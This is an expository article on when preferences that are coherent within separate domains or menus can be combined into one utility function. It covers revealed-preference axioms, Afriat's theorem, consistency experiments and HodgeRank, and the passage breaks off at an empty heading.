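# Can locally coherent preferences be combined into one consistent utility function?

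## What do locally coherent and globally consistent preferences mean?

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, and programmers use them to specify what a machine should aim for. Their main appeal is that one function replaces a long list of separate preferences. But nobody observes the whole list. An economist or an adviser sees choices from separate menus, or answers to separate sets of questions about money and health. Each batch can be coherent on its own even when no single function fits them all.

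Someone might prefer apples to pears and yogurt to cheese, but also pears to yogurt and cheese to apples. These preferences form a cycle: apples over pears, pears over yogurt, yogurt over cheese, and cheese over apples. They are coherent within fruit and within dairy, but no ranking of all four foods agrees with all of them. The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses a case with this structure to test methods for repairing preferences.

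### Rankings and numbers

An agent's preference relation is written ≽, where A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B, if both hold. The relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C.

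A function u represents the relation when A ≽ B holds exactly if u(A) ≥ u(B). Any relation with such a function must be complete and transitive, because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive on numbers. With finitely many options, every complete and transitive relation also has such a function. One example assigns each option the number of options that the agent ranks no higher than it.

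Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when the set of options is infinite. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares bundles by the amount of one good and looks at a second good only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits this example to the economist Gérard Debreu. If both amounts vary continuously, every amount of the first good needs its own interval of utility numbers, and these intervals cannot overlap. Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are more amounts than rational numbers, so no utility function exists. Requiring the preferences to be continuous rules out such cases.

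So far the numbers carry order and nothing else. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 100, 2 and 1. To give the gaps between numbers a meaning one needs more information, and the usual source is choice under risk. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and imposed four axioms:

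- Completeness, now over all lotteries.
- Transitivity, likewise.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: L ≽ M holds exactly when the agent also ranks "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as high as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

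An agent satisfies all four exactly when it ranks all lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function on the outcomes. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so if u works, the functions that work are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

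Suppose the person also ranks plums below pears, and is indifferent between a pear for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a plum. If u(apple) = 1 and u(plum) = 0, then u(pear) must be 0.7. Squaring the three numbers would keep the order but give the pear 0.49, while the gamble's expected utility would still be 0.7, so the squared function would not represent the indifference. On any scale that represents the person's preferences over gambles, the step from plum to pear is therefore 7/3 as large as the step from pear to apple. This ratio reflects which gambles the person would accept. It is doubtful that it also measures how much more the person enjoys the pear, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of utility from the older notion of utility as pleasure.

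### Domains, overlaps and the three-option cycle

A domain is a set of options within which someone observes the agent's preferences. Preferences are locally coherent if each domain has its own utility function. They are globally consistent if a single function u, defined on all the options, agrees with every local one. That is, for any A and B in a domain with local function uᵢ, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when uᵢ(A) ≥ uᵢ(B). The numbers can differ as long as the order within each domain is the same. Expected utility has a stricter requirement because the differences between utilities also matter. Within each domain, u must equal auᵢ + b for some positive a and some b.

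The overlap of two domains is the set of options they share. If a global function exists, two domains must rank their shared options alike, since both rankings come from the same u. It would be convenient if the converse held, so that one could compare domains two at a time and stop there. It doesn't hold, and three options are enough to show it:

| Domain | Preference | A local utility function |
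|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A ≻ B | A = 1, B = 0 |
| {B, C} | B ≻ C | B = 1, C = 0 |
| {C, A} | C ≻ A | C = 1, A = 0 |

Each domain is coherent, and any two share exactly one option. Two rankings cannot disagree about a single option, so the domains agree on every overlap. But a global utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The food example has the same structure, with four two-option domains instead of three.

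*Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality* (Sheng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses this pattern to introduce a problem in physics, where results can fit together within each experiment even though no single assignment of values fits all the experiments. It illustrates the problem with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three beams in which every corner looks possible but the whole object is impossible. Data without this problem form what mathematicians call a sheaf, which means that whenever the pieces match on their overlaps, exactly one whole agrees with all of them. Rankings do not form a sheaf, although ordinary functions with fixed values do.

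Rescaling the local utility functions can make their numbers match at two of the overlaps, but never at all three. Suppose A = 2 and B = 1 on {A, B}. On {B, C}, B can stay at 1, with C lower, at 0. Matching both functions on {A, C} would then require A = 2 and C = 0, but C must be higher than A there.

Local utility functions over gambles can fail to combine for a subtler reason. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, lets preferences vary with the agent's state of information, and an expected-utility function may then exist in a neighbourhood of every state. His local result requires that, in each neighbourhood, the agent either strictly prefers some lottery to another or is indifferent among all of them. But the strictly ranked pair may differ between neighbourhoods, so the local functions may not combine into a global one. A somewhat stronger comparability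 condition guarantees that they do.

For strict rankings of finitely many options, Sargsyan (2025), in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, draws an arrow from each option to every option that some domain ranks below it, and proves that a common ranking exists exactly when no path of arrows returns to its start. A path that returns rules out a common ranking because each option on it would have to rank above itself. If there is no such path, some option has no arrow pointing at it. That option can go at the top, and repeating this step with the remaining options ranks them all.

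If ties are possible, the test has to exclude any cycle that contains even one strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between any two neighbours, but prefers the cup with no sugar to the cup with 999 grains. This example has only one strict preference, so a test that excluded only cycles made up entirely of strict preferences would not rule it out. Yet no utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give all thousand cups the same number and also give the first cup a higher number than the last.

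The test is quick when someone has written out all the comparisons, but it can be very slow when preferences come as rules. *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time* studies a formal language for conditional preferences, such as white wine over red if the main course is fish. Twenty yes-or-no attributes describe more than a million options, and a handful of rules can imply comparisons among all of them. Checking global consistency in this language is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known, and it stays that hard even when the preferences are locally consistent. The paper gives a condition that guarantees consistency and is quick to check in many practical settings.

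### No ranking, one ranking or many

If we remove the two comparisons across groups from the food example, we are left with apple over pear and yogurt over cheese, in two domains that share no option. A joint ranking then exists, because we can place all the fruit above all the dairy. This always works for domains without shared options. To represent the ranking with numbers, we can compress the fruit utilities into the range between 1 and 2 and the dairy utilities into the range between 0 and 1.

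But ranking all the dairy above all the fruit works equally well, as does any interleaving of the two lists. Two fruits and two dairy products have six joint rankings without ties. In general, lists of m and n options have (m + n)!/(m! n!) such rankings, or 184,756 for two lists of ten. Whether a global ranking exists and whether it is unique are separate questions, and data that settle one may provide no information about the other.

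Restoring the deleted comparisons one at a time shows how more data can make an underdetermined problem look solved and then make it impossible. If the person prefers pears to yogurt, only one of the six rankings remains: apple, pear, yogurt, cheese. If the person also prefers cheese to apples, no ranking remains, although that comparison alone would also have left exactly one.

*Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (2013) describes exactly which utility functions fit an incomplete record of preferences. Each way of completing the record into a full ranking, ties allowed, corresponds to one class of utility functions that all order the options the same way. A learner who reports "the" utility function of a person with an incomplete record has picked one of these classes, and the learner's method determined which one. It is also hard to find out how many classes there were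 to choose from. Sargsyan notes that detecting a cycle takes little time, but counting the compatible rankings is #P-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Expected utility reduces the freedom but doesn't remove it. Suppose the person's choices among fruit gambles fit one utility function, u, and their choices among dairy gambles fit another, v. If we keep u and replace v with av + b, for any positive a and any b, the two functions still fit both sets of choices. Changing b moves all dairy options up or down relative to fruit, and changing a alters how much a difference between dairy options counts relative to a difference between fruit options. Choices among fruit gambles and among dairy gambles, taken separately, can't determine a or b, however many we observe.

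An unranked pair is also different from a tied one. Indifference means that A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, while an incomplete preference means that neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such gaps by whether they can close. Sometimes a person has a settled ranking and only needs to think to discover it. Sometimes the gap could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Other gaps may never close, and the entry's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Filling in a number is harmless if it matches a settled ranking, but in the panda example it would attribute to the person a preference they don't have.

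### Four senses of "local"

So far, a domain has been a menu, meaning a set of whole options offered together, as in a question or a shop. Sargsyan's practical examples include search engines that each rank only the pages they have indexed, and reviewers who each see only some of the submissions. Menus typically overlap only in part, so hidden cycles are the main worry.

In consumer theory, "local" instead refers to the small neighbourhood of a bundle, which is a list of quantities of goods. There one observes a trade-off rate. For instance, a person with four apples and a litre of milk would give up roughly two apples for a second litre. There are infinitely many such neighbourhoods and the problem is to add up rates, so cycles take a different form. *Limit cycles in local preference optimization* considers a consumer who doesn't know in advance which affordable bundle is best and keeps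 moving in some preferred direction. This is guaranteed to reach the best bundle only if the preferences are transitive or the consumer always takes the direction of fastest improvement. Otherwise the consumer may end up circling, even though every step is an improvement.

In a third usage, the local pieces are parts of a utility function, each covering some attributes of an option or one area of life, such as health or money. Say a flat's utility is u₁(size, district) + u₂(district, commute). Adding any function of the district to u₁ and subtracting it from u₂ leaves every flat's total unchanged. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) concludes that a number from one of these parts has no meaning by itself, since utility can "flow" between parts through the attribute they share. The uniqueness problem is therefore the reverse of the one in the food case, because one global function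 can be split into local ones in infinitely many ways.

Finally, a domain may be a frame, a way of presenting a choice that leaves the options unchanged. A shopper might prefer a yogurt to a pear when the yogurt's label reads "90% fat-free" and the pear to the yogurt when it reads "10% fat". Both domains contain the same options, so the preferences contradict each other directly rather than through a longer cycle.

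That diagnosis assumes that the two yogurts are the same option, which people can dispute. *consistencies as meta preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose. These preferences look like a cycle. But if the person lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose, the options are really "San Francisco on a working day" and so on, and the preferences no longer form a cycle. This defence has no natural stopping point. niplav (2023) observes that defenders of expected utility, when pressed, tend to say that the options are entire histories of the universe, which makes any behaviour compatible with maximizing expected utility. No history happens twice, so no one could observe an agent ranking the same pair in two ways. We can call preferences inconsistent only if we describe the options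 coarsely enough for the same option to come up again.

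## When do choices from separate menus fit one ranking?

A record of choices from overlapping menus ranks some pairs of options and leaves many others unranked. If the record is a finite list of strict rankings without cycles, an observer can rank all the options from the top down. But an infinite set of options may have no top option, and real records contain ties. Two theorems, from 1930 and 1976, cover the general case.

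### Filling the gaps in a record

A strict partial order is a transitive relation that never ranks an option above itself but may leave some pairs unranked. Edward Szpilrajn proved that every strict partial order can be extended to a total one, which keeps the existing rankings and ranks every remaining pair of different options.

The proof ranks one unranked pair at a time. If a and b are unranked, it puts a above b. To stay transitive, the order must then also put everything at or above a over everything at or below b. An option would end up above itself only if it was already both at or above a and at or below b. That is impossible, because b would then already have ranked above a. With finitely many options, repeating this step ranks every pair. With infinitely many, the proof uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to obtain an extension that cannot be extended further. This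 extension must be total, because the same step would extend it if any pair were still unranked.

At each step, the unranked options a and b could have been placed in either order. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) includes a stronger result. If the record ranks no two options in a group against each other, any ordering of that group can be extended to a complete ranking that agrees with the record. *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* (2017) credits Dushnik and Miller with the related result that the total extensions of a strict partial order all agree on exactly the pairs it already ranked. Szpilrajn's theorem therefore guarantees a complete ranking but adds no information about the agent.

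Szpilrajn's theorem assumes that the record is already transitive, and records often aren't. Someone may have ranked A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, without ever having faced A and C together. Kotaro Suzumura's theorem allows for this, and for ties. He called a relation consistent if it contains no chain of the form

x₁ ≻ x₂ ≽ x₃ ≽ … ≽ xₙ ≽ x₁.

*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) restates his result: a relation is consistent exactly when some complete and transitive relation contains it and keeps its strict preferences strict. Without the condition on strict preferences, every relation would qualify, because universal indifference is complete and transitive and contains every relation. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes that every transitive relation is consistent, but a consistent relation need not be transitive. The record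 of A, B and C is a simple example.

A chain of this form rules out a complete ranking, because it would force x₁ strictly above itself. If there is no such chain, we can construct a ranking. We first add every comparison that a chain of weak preferences implies, so A now ranks at least as high as C. This cannot turn a strict preference x ≻ y into a tie, because a chain leading from y back to x would complete a forbidden cycle. We then treat tied options as a single item. These items form a strict partial order, and by Szpilrajn's theorem that order extends to a complete ranking. The thousand cups of ever sweeter coffee fail Suzumura's test because one strict preference closes a long chain of ties.

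### The axioms of revealed preference

Each purchase provides many comparisons, because the buyer rejects everything else they could afford. Suppose that on day t a consumer faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ, and write pₜ·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. If pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, the consumer could have bought xₛ and didn't, which reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, written xₜ R xₛ. If xₛ cost less than xₜ on day t, the preference is strict, written xₜ P xₛ, because the consumer could have bought xₛ plus a little more of everything.

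This assumes that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some such assumption no purchase could ever conflict with another, because a consumer who is indifferent among all bundles might buy anything. It also assumes that the consumer can spend leftover money on something. In one of their examples, two goods are priced at 3 and 2, then at 2 and 3, and someone buys the more expensive one both times. If the goods come only in whole units, the money saved by buying the cheaper one is too little to buy anything else, so a person who values the two goods equally could behave this way.

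Economists use three conditions on R and P:

- The weak axiom (Paul Samuelson, 1938): if xₜ R xₛ and the two bundles differ, then xₛ R xₜ does not hold.
- The strong axiom (Hendrik Houthakker, 1950): no chain of R, of any length, returns to its start through bundles that are not all the same.
- The generalized axiom, or GARP (Hal Varian, 1982): no chain of R returns to its start if any of its links is strict.

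GARP applies Suzumura's condition to purchases, treating the chosen bundle as strictly preferred to any bundle that would have cost less. The strong axiom also forbids cycles made up of ties, so it suits a consumer who has a single best bundle in every budget. The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time.

Consider a shopper who buys one item a day, each time spending 2:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Bought |
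|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | one apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one loaf |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | one cheese |

On day 1 the shopper pays 2 for the apple when the loaf costs 1, which reveals a strict preference for the apple over the loaf. It reveals nothing about the cheese, which cost 3 and was unaffordable. Similarly, day 2 reveals a strict preference for the loaf over the cheese, and day 3 for the cheese over the apple. No two days conflict. On day 2, for instance, the shopper couldn't have afforded the apple. The purchases therefore satisfy the weak axiom, but together they form a cycle and violate the other two axioms. Having to buy whole units doesn't explain the cycle, because each day the shopper chose one item when the same money would have bought two of the cheaper one.

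Suppose a person picks the apple from {apple, loaf}, the loaf from {loaf, cheese} and the cheese from {cheese, apple}. If the observer also sees them choose from a menu of exactly these three options, this cycle must violate the weak axiom, because they rejected whichever option they pick when it was paired with one of the others. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) uses this reasoning to derive transitivity from the weak axiom. The reasoning assumes that adding a third option doesn't change people's choices between two, but it often does. Budgets never offer this three-item menu, since any budget that includes all three items also includes many other bundles. For an arbitrary collection of menus, Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 1966 result by Marcel Richter. It has the same form as GARP, except that a strict link means that the person chose one option and rejected another from the same menu.

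### Afriat's theorem

Suzumura's theorem supplies a complete ranking, but a ranking of infinitely many bundles may have no utility function, as the lexicographic example showed. For purchases, Sydney Afriat proved a stronger result in 1967. Say that a utility function fits the data if every purchased bundle has at least as much utility as anything else that was affordable that day. For any finite list of purchases, three statements are equivalent:

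- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one pair for each day, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all s and t.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the data.

In these inequalities, uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on day t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth that day. If xₛ would have cost 3 more than xₜ on day t, then uₛ can be at most 3λₜ higher than uₜ. A concave function never rises above its tangents, and the inequalities impose this at the purchased bundles.

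To test a data set and build a utility function from it:

1. For every pair of days, compare what the consumer spent on day t with what xₛ would have cost at that day's prices. Note each R and P.
2. Join these links into chains, and note every pair of bundles that some chain connects.
3. Look for a chain from xₜ to xₛ together with xₛ P xₜ. If there is one, no increasing utility function fits.
4. Otherwise solve the inequalities. A linear program will do it, and Dziewulski and colleagues also give a direct recipe. Start with the bundles at the top of the chains, with u = 0 and λ = 1. Then work downwards, giving each lower level the highest u, up to 0, that the bundles above it allow. Make each λ just large enough for the inequalities to hold, but at least 1.
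5. Define U(x) as the smallest, over all days t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

For the shopper's three days, the inequalities include u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁, u₃ ≤ u₂ − λ₂ and u₁ ≤ u₃ − λ₃. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ ≤ 0, which is impossible because every λ must be positive.

Now change one price, so that an apple costs 3 on day 3. Buying the cheese then reveals nothing about the apple, and the cycle becomes a chain from apple to loaf to cheese. The recipe gives utilities of 0, −1 and −2, which we can raise by 2 to get 2, 1 and 0, with λ equal to 1, 1 and 2. For a apples, b loaves and c cheeses, the utility function is

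U = min{2a + b + 3c, 3a + 2b + c − 1, 6a + 6b + 4c − 4}.

The first term is the cost of the bundle at day 1 prices, so no bundle within that day's budget of 2 can score above 2, the apple's score. The other terms likewise ensure that no bundle within budget on the loaf's day or the cheese's day scores above that day's choice.

The function is concave because the minimum of linear functions is always concave, so its concavity is not evidence about the shopper. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that, by Afriat's theorem, no finite set of purchases can distinguish a consumer with concave utility from one who merely always wants a little more of something.

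### Two goods and three

If the shop had sold only two goods, the weak axiom would have been enough. Hugh Rose proved this in 1958, and Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock give a more general argument in *Transitivity of preferences*. If each day's prices are divided by that day's spending, every budget equals 1. Suppose that x₁ R x₂ R x₃ R x₁, and that each good's price on day 1 is at most a weighted average of its prices on days 2 and 3, with the same weights for all goods. The bundle x₃ costs 1 on day 3 and at most 1 on day 2, so it costs at most 1 at the averaged prices, and therefore at most 1 on day 1. This means x₁ R x₃, but x₃ R x₁ as well, which violates the weak axiom. A similar argument works if one day's prices are at least as high as such an average of the other two days' prices.

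With two goods, one of these conditions always holds. If the three price lists are plotted as points in a plane, one point may be at least as high as another in both coordinates, which meets one of the conditions. Otherwise the points run downwards from left to right, and the middle one lies on, above or below the line between the outer two, which also meets one. Longer cycles reduce to the same comparison of three price lists. With three goods, all the conditions can fail. The shopper's price lists are rotations of one another, and none lies wholly above or below an average of the other two.

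A cycle like the one in the three-day example can exist without a conflict between any two purchases, however many shopping days are observed. David Gale's 1960 example specifies what a consumer buys at every possible combination of three prices and a budget. No two of these purchases conflict, but some of them form a cycle, which *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (Hosoya, 2022) retraces. At prices (9, 16, 12) the consumer spends 9 on one unit of the first good, although (0.6, 0, 0.3) also costs 9. On another budget the consumer buys (0.6, 0, 0.3) when (0.3, 0, 0.6) is affordable, and on a third buys (0.3, 0, 0.6) when one unit of the third good is affordable. These three steps lead from the first good to the third, three similar ones lead to the second, and three more lead back to the first. Hosoya also found a gap in Gale's proof, which relied on a condition for smooth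 demand functions and so ruled out only differentiable utility functions. The nine-step cycle, which is also in Gale's paper, closes the gap.

Cherchye and colleagues' condition involves only prices and spending, so they could check it without looking at what people bought. In a Spanish survey with eight observations on 15 goods for each of 1,585 households, the budgets of 69% of households ruled out any cycle that satisfies the weak axiom. In 25 years of British data on three categories of goods, only 2.4% of all triples of years allowed one.

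### How consistent are people's purchases?

A single violation is enough to fail GARP, so researchers usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, a number between 0 and 1. For a given e, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if e times the spending on day t would have been enough to buy xₛ that day, and as strictly preferred only if money would have been left over. Lowering e discards the comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines the index as the supremum of the values of e at which the data satisfy GARP.

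In the shopper's cycle, each purchase cost 2 and the rejected item cost 1, so we compare 2e with 1 at each link. If e is above 0.5, all three links are strict and the cycle remains. At 0.5 they become ties, which GARP allows, so the index is 0.5. We would have to ignore half of the shopper's budget to make the choices consistent. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019) has a milder cycle, in which the consumer spends 22 each time and passes up a bundle costing 13, so the index is 13/22, or about 0.59.

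The index depends on the least wasteful choice in a cycle. If the loaf had cost 1.8 on day 1, the index would rise to 0.9, even though the shopper's other two choices would be just as wasteful. The Houtman–Maks index instead measures the largest share of choices that are consistent with each other. It would be two thirds in both cases, because dropping any one day breaks the cycle.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran the best-known large experiment, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014). They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times, at exchange rates that varied randomly. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be the one. At the end, the computer picked one round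 and paid 0.25 euros per point.

The index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's violations. Low-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points lower than high-income participants, and older participants scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. They concluded that the index captures an ability to make good decisions across different areas of life.

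More recent evidence casts doubt on that conclusion. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar task with 22 budgets to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The index averaged 0.941, and 28% of participants had no violations. The index averaged 0.946 for the same people's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years, but the two scores were essentially uncorrelated across customers. Among another 302 customers, correlations between scores on three experimental tasks (dividing money between risky accounts, dividing it with a stranger, and buying food) ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

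Despite the missing correlation, consistency in the experiment may still be related to consistency in the supermarket, because the supermarket measure is so noisy that it would correlate weakly with anything. When Chen and colleagues compared each person's choices with random reshufflings of them, they could distinguish 77% of participants from a random chooser at the 5% level in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket.

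The main tasks in both studies involved only two goods, either two accounts or meat and vegetables, so by Rose's theorem they could not have detected a shopper like ours, whose purchases conflict only as a group. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that transitivity therefore adds nothing to the test in the Dutch experiment. Aguiar and colleagues cite an analysis of another portfolio experiment that found violations of GARP beyond those of its pairwise version.

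### What a pass leaves open

If prices stay fixed and only income changes, each smaller budget lies inside the larger ones, so purchases that use up the budget always satisfy GARP. A violation is possible only if budgets cross, and even then it may be unlikely. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) calculate the share of all possible choices that would satisfy GARP. In their example with two crossing budgets and two goods, the share is 40/49, or about 82%. Adding a third good raises it to about 95%.

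They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying but stay within fixed bounds. This happens because every cycle has at least one link in which prices, relative to the budget, are higher on average on the day of the choice than on the day the consumer bought the rejected bundle. The consumer could have afforded the rejected bundle at those higher prices only if it was concentrated on the goods that had risen least or become cheaper. With many goods, very few possible bundles are that concentrated. In simulations with price variation taken from American grocery data, more than 90% of possible choices passed with ten purchases and nine goods. With 50 purchases, the share reached 95% by 20 goods. A household's full grocery record may therefore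 satisfy GARP simply because almost any set of purchases would.

Assuming that preferences divide into separate groups of goods makes the test harder to pass. With 24 goods and ten purchases, Crawford and Tian find that assuming six groups of four lowers the share that passes from nearly 100% to at most 7%. A failure might then mean only that the assumed grouping was wrong.

Random choice is a much weaker explanation for the experimental scores. When Chen and colleagues simulated random choices on their 22 budgets, 1.5% of the simulated scores exceeded 0.9. However, a consistent participant might still be choosing badly. Someone who puts every point into the first account satisfies GARP, even though the second account is equally likely to pay and often gives more points for the same budget. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each participant's choices with the two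 accounts swapped, then recomputed the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

Even a consistent and sensible record fits many utility functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the function built from Afriat's inequalities is not unique and carries only order. The other candidates are not just rescaled versions of it. For the shopper's corrected record, where an apple costs 3 on day 3, the inequalities also allow utilities of 6, 3 and 0 with λ equal to 1, 3 and 6. These give

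V = min{2a + b + 3c + 4, 9a + 6b + 3c − 3, 18a + 18b + 12c − 12}.

U and V both fit all three purchases, and both rank one loaf above one cheese. But U ranks four loaves above four cheeses, with utilities of 4 and 3, while V ranks them the other way, with utilities of 8 and 9. A friend who wanted to bring the shopper four of one or the other could not tell from these purchases which the shopper would prefer.

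## Can comparisons pass every local check and still form a cycle?

No two of the shopper's three purchases conflicted, so only a check of all three together could find the cycle. If the agent has compared every pair of options, checking every set of three is enough to find any cycle, because transitivity is a condition on three options at a time. But most records have gaps, and a longer cycle can run through options that the agent never compared three at a time. Whether this can happen depends on which pairs the agent has compared. The mathematics is simplest when the record includes the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

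### Margins on a network

The agent's comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each option and a line between any two options the agent has compared. Each line is labeled with a margin Y(A, B), the amount by which A beats B. The margin is negative if B beats A, and Y(B, A) = −Y(A, B). A margin might be the difference between two ratings, the price the agent would pay to swap B for A, or the log-odds that the agent chooses A over B in repeated choices. All the margins must use the same unit.

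Scores reproduce the margins if Y(A, B) = s(A) − s(B) for every compared pair. The scores s are then a utility function whose differences also have a meaning, and mathematicians call margins of this form a gradient. Such margins sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts (2010) point out in *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* that the converse also holds. If every loop sums to zero, we can give one option a score of 0 and work outwards along the lines to score the others, and the route we take will not affect the scores.

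This works almost perfectly for exchange rates. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010) took the rates between seven currencies on one day in 2007 and used their logarithms as margins, so that multiplying rates became adding margins. A dollar bought 0.6869 euros and a euro bought 0.6974 pounds, which multiply to 0.4790, the direct rate from dollars to pounds. Every triangle of currencies was consistent in this way, so a single list of values fitted all the rates, and nobody could profit by exchanging money in a circle.

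A ranking can agree with every comparison even when no scores reproduce the margins. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 2. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three comparisons, but scores that reproduced the first two margins would put A ahead of C by 5, not 2. A loop whose signed margins have a nonzero sum is therefore not always a cycle of preferences. But every cycle with a strict preference has a nonzero sum, because none of its margins is negative and at least one is positive.

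### The best scores and what they leave over

If no scores fit exactly, we can look for the ones that minimize

Σ w(x, y) · [Y(x, y) − (s(x) − s(y))]²,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and w(x, y) is a weight, such as the number of times the agent made the comparison. Hirani and colleagues trace this least-squares method to a 1976 scheme for ranking football teams. At the minimum, each option's fitted margins have the same weighted total as its recorded margins. If the agent has compared every pair and the weights are equal, an option's score is simply its total margin divided by the number of options.

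In the example with margins of 3, 2 and 2, the scores are 5/3 for A, −1/3 for B and −4/3 for C. The fitted margins are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Subtracting them from the recorded margins leaves A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and C ahead of A by 1. These remaining margins form a pure circulation, even though the original preferences contained no cycle.

Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, also analyses the leftover. It uses a result called the Hodge decomposition, which splits any set of margins in exactly one way into three parts:

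- The gradient part consists of the differences between the best-fitting scores.
- The curl part is a sum of circulations around triangles of options that the agent has compared with one another. With equal weights, each circulation adds the same amount to all three margins of its triangle.
- The harmonic part is the rest. It sums to zero around every triangle, and each option's wins and losses in it cancel, but no scores can reproduce any of it.

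The curl of a triangle is the sum of its margins, Y(A, B) + Y(B, C) + Y(C, A), which is 3 in the example. The three parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the recorded margins. Here 17 = 14 + 3 + 0, so the scores account for 14/17, or 82%, of the total. The names come from vector calculus, where similar conditions determine whether trade-off rates at neighbouring bundles come from one utility function.

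Jiang and colleagues tried the method on Netflix ratings of six films. Viewers had compared every pair, and the inconsistent part made up between 0.3% and 1.2% of the squared margins, depending on how the margins were computed. The fit was very good overall but poor for one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*. In two triangles containing both films, the inconsistency on that pair was 3.6 and 4.1 times as large as the gap between their scores. Two ways of computing the margins put *Witness* higher, and a third put *October Sky* higher. When the inconsistent part is mostly curl, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the order of options that are far apart in the ranking, but not that of close neighbours.

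### A ring of four options

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 1, and that the agent has compared no other pair. These preferences form a cycle, but no three of the options have all been compared with one another, so no triangle check can fail. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, works through the same cycle with margins of 2 and warns that its curl is 0, not the 8 one might expect.

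Each option beats one neighbour by 1 and loses to the other by 1, so its recorded margins total zero. Its fitted margins must also total zero, so its score is the average of its two neighbours' scores. For the option with the highest score, this is possible only if both neighbours score the same as it does. Repeating this argument around the ring shows that all four scores are equal, so the gradient part is zero. The curl part is also zero because there are no triangles, so the entire record is harmonic.

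What if we ask the agent to compare A with C? Say A beats C by m, where m can be any number, including a negative one. This creates two triangles:

| Margin of A over C | Sum around A, B, C | Sum around A, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| m | 2 − m | 2 + m |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 4 | 0 |

The two sums always total 4, because the new margin counts once in each direction and cancels, so at least one triangle must fail whatever the answer. The same is true if we ignore the margins and look only at which option the agent prefers. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle, and if C beats A, then A, B and C do. If the agent is indifferent, both triangles contain a cycle with two strict preferences. The ring passed the triangle check only because the agent had not yet compared A and C.

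### Holes in the data

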